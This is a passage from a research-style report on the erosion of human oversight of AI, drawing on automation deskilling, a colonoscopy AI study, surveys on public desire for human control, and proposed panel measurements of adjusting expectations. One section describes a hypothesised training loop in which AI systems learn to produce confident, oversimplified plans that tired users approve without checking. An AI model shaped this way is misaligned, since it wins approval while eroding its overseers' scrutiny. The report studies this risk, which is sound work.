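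The paper connects this to a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The studies it cites support parts of this claim, but most of that evidence covers short periods or comes from people's own accounts.

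Its more original argument concerns training. Developers often use human approval as a sign that an AI system has done well, which could create a reinforcing loop:

1. Tired users approve plans they have only skimmed.
2. Developers count these approvals as successes and use them to train the system.
3. Training favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
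4. Users find such plans even easier to approve without thinking.

Developers need not intend any of this. It is enough that approval and careful approval look the same in the data.

The paper calls this a potential loop. Anthropic's experiment supports the first step, at least for paid testers. The third step is plausible because, in research the paper cites, users preferred AI systems that flattered them. The paper cites no study that followed the whole loop in a working product. One test it proposes is whether an agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

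If the loop exists, it would reduce checking directly, even if people still thought just as much checking was necessary. In the model it would be a drain that grows as performance falls. Expectations might fall later, once people had got used to less checking.

### Skill after AI use

The 21% fall in detection mentioned earlier comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination. It was active on some dates but not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

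Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

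Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

On days when the AI system was active, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, according to Healthcare in Europe. That is also below the rate before the clinics had the system, even though earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the second explanation is even partly right, the loss of skill was smaller than 6 points.

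The study measured what the doctors found but not what detection rate they considered acceptable. They may have held the same standard throughout and not noticed that they were falling short of it. They may also have been as able as before but less attentive, because they had come to expect help.

The speed of the decline matters most for the scenarios in the previous section. If unaided performance can fall this much within a few months, people may lose some of their ability to take work back well before their expectations adjust.

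### What people say they want

Among surveys, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the goal itself. The researchers asked Swiss adults who should make seven kinds of decision, including granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. Respondents could choose AI alone, AI with human oversight, a human with AI advice, or a human alone.

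About 1,500 people answered the question in early 2022, and a separate sample of similar size answered it in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Across all seven decisions, the share of answers in favour of a human alone rose from 18% to 25.5%, while support for AI with human oversight fell from 30% to 26%. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), the average answer rose from about 2.7 to 2.9, so demand for human control grew, though not dramatically.

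This need not contradict a floating goal, which should fall as AI takes over. Swiss banks and prisons probably did not hand over many such decisions in 17 months, so actual control in these areas may hardly have changed. But AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled, and many people may have thought about the question seriously for the first time. The survey shows that expectations can rise in response to news before people have lost any control, but not how expectations respond to a loss that has already happened.

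American surveys are more recent, but their questions are further from the goal.

| Measure among US adults | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% (2024) | 61% (2025) |
| Feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) |
| Use AI chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (2026) |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The question concerns G − P, because people who want more control feel they have less than they expect. The share who want more control could rise because people expect more, or because they have less and expect the same. Some of the increase also came from people making up their minds, as the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%. Among the rest, the share who wanted more control rose only from 74% to 78%.

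Almost all of the increase in the second row happened between 2022 and 2023. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, including in the June 2026 survey, even though chatbot use has grown considerably (Pew Research Center, 2026). This resembles the ward with a steady drain, where the gap stayed constant while the standard and performance both fell. But concern would also stay level if neither people's standards nor their sense of control had changed, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

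By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that the share of voters who say AI worries them has fallen over three years to about four in ten. The people who use AI most are the most optimistic. Using AI may have made them less worried, or they may use it more because they were never worried. Either way, less worry doesn't necessarily mean a lower standard, since people may worry less because they think human control is secure.

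People can use AI more without lowering their standards. In Pew's 2025 survey, 73% of Americans were willing to let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks, although a majority wanted more control over it. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year, while people remained more comfortable with news produced mainly by humans.

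All these surveys report totals for a whole population. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) instead follows the same museum staff through four waves of interviews between 2023 and 2026. Their resistance to AI appeared to soften, but the group shrank from 23 people to 19. Those who left included its only two collection researchers, one of whom had strongly opposed AI. Such departures, like staff turnover, can change the average even if nobody's opinion changes. According to the study, the annual interviews may also have encouraged people to present their experience as a story of steady growth.

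### Measurements that could fix the adjustment time

None of these data identify T for expectations of human control. To identify it, researchers would need to ask the same people several times how much human control there should be over a particular task, and record how much there is.

For their Pew report on control, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed a standing panel whose members have agreed to take part regularly. Pew could ask these members how much control they think humans should have over, say, medical diagnoses, and how much they believe humans have now. The first answer would give the goal, and the difference between the two would give the gap. Asking the same people again later would show who had changed their mind.

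The task would also need a clear change in actual control at a known time, such as Anthropic's new default. That default applied to individual and team plans from 14 August, while large companies and some other customers kept the old one for longer. Researchers could have asked users in both groups what share of actions a human should approve, before the change and several times after it. Answers from users still on the old default would have shown how much opinion was shifting for other reasons.

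It would take at least three rounds of questions to tell how fast people's standards are moving and where they will settle. Suppose the share of actions that humans approve drops from 60% to 10%, and users who first said 60% was right say 45% three months later. Their standard could be moving slowly toward 10%, or quickly toward 35%, where it would settle if they gave equal weight to current practice and an outside standard of 60%. A third round would distinguish these cases.

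| Users' standard | Before | After 3 months | After 6 months | Adjustment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving toward 10% | 60% | 45% | 34.5% | 8.4 months |
| Moving toward 35% | 60% | 45% | 39% | 3.3 months |

If G₀, G₁ and G₂ are the answers in three surveys a time h apart, then

T = −h / ln((G₁ − G₂) / (G₀ − G₁))

This works whatever level the standard is moving toward, as long as it follows simple smoothing and actual control stays at its new level. But the two cases in the table differ by only 4.5 points after six months, so a real study would need many participants or more rounds. It would also need to track people who stopped using the tool, since they may be the ones with the highest standards.

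The same study could plant harmless errors in the AI system's work to measure attention, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests, and have people do some tasks alone to measure skill. Researchers should also ask participants how reliable they believe the AI system is. If the standard fell only among people who had good evidence that the system had improved, they would probably be responding to that evidence. If it fell just as fast among people who had seen no such evidence, they would more likely be getting used to less control.
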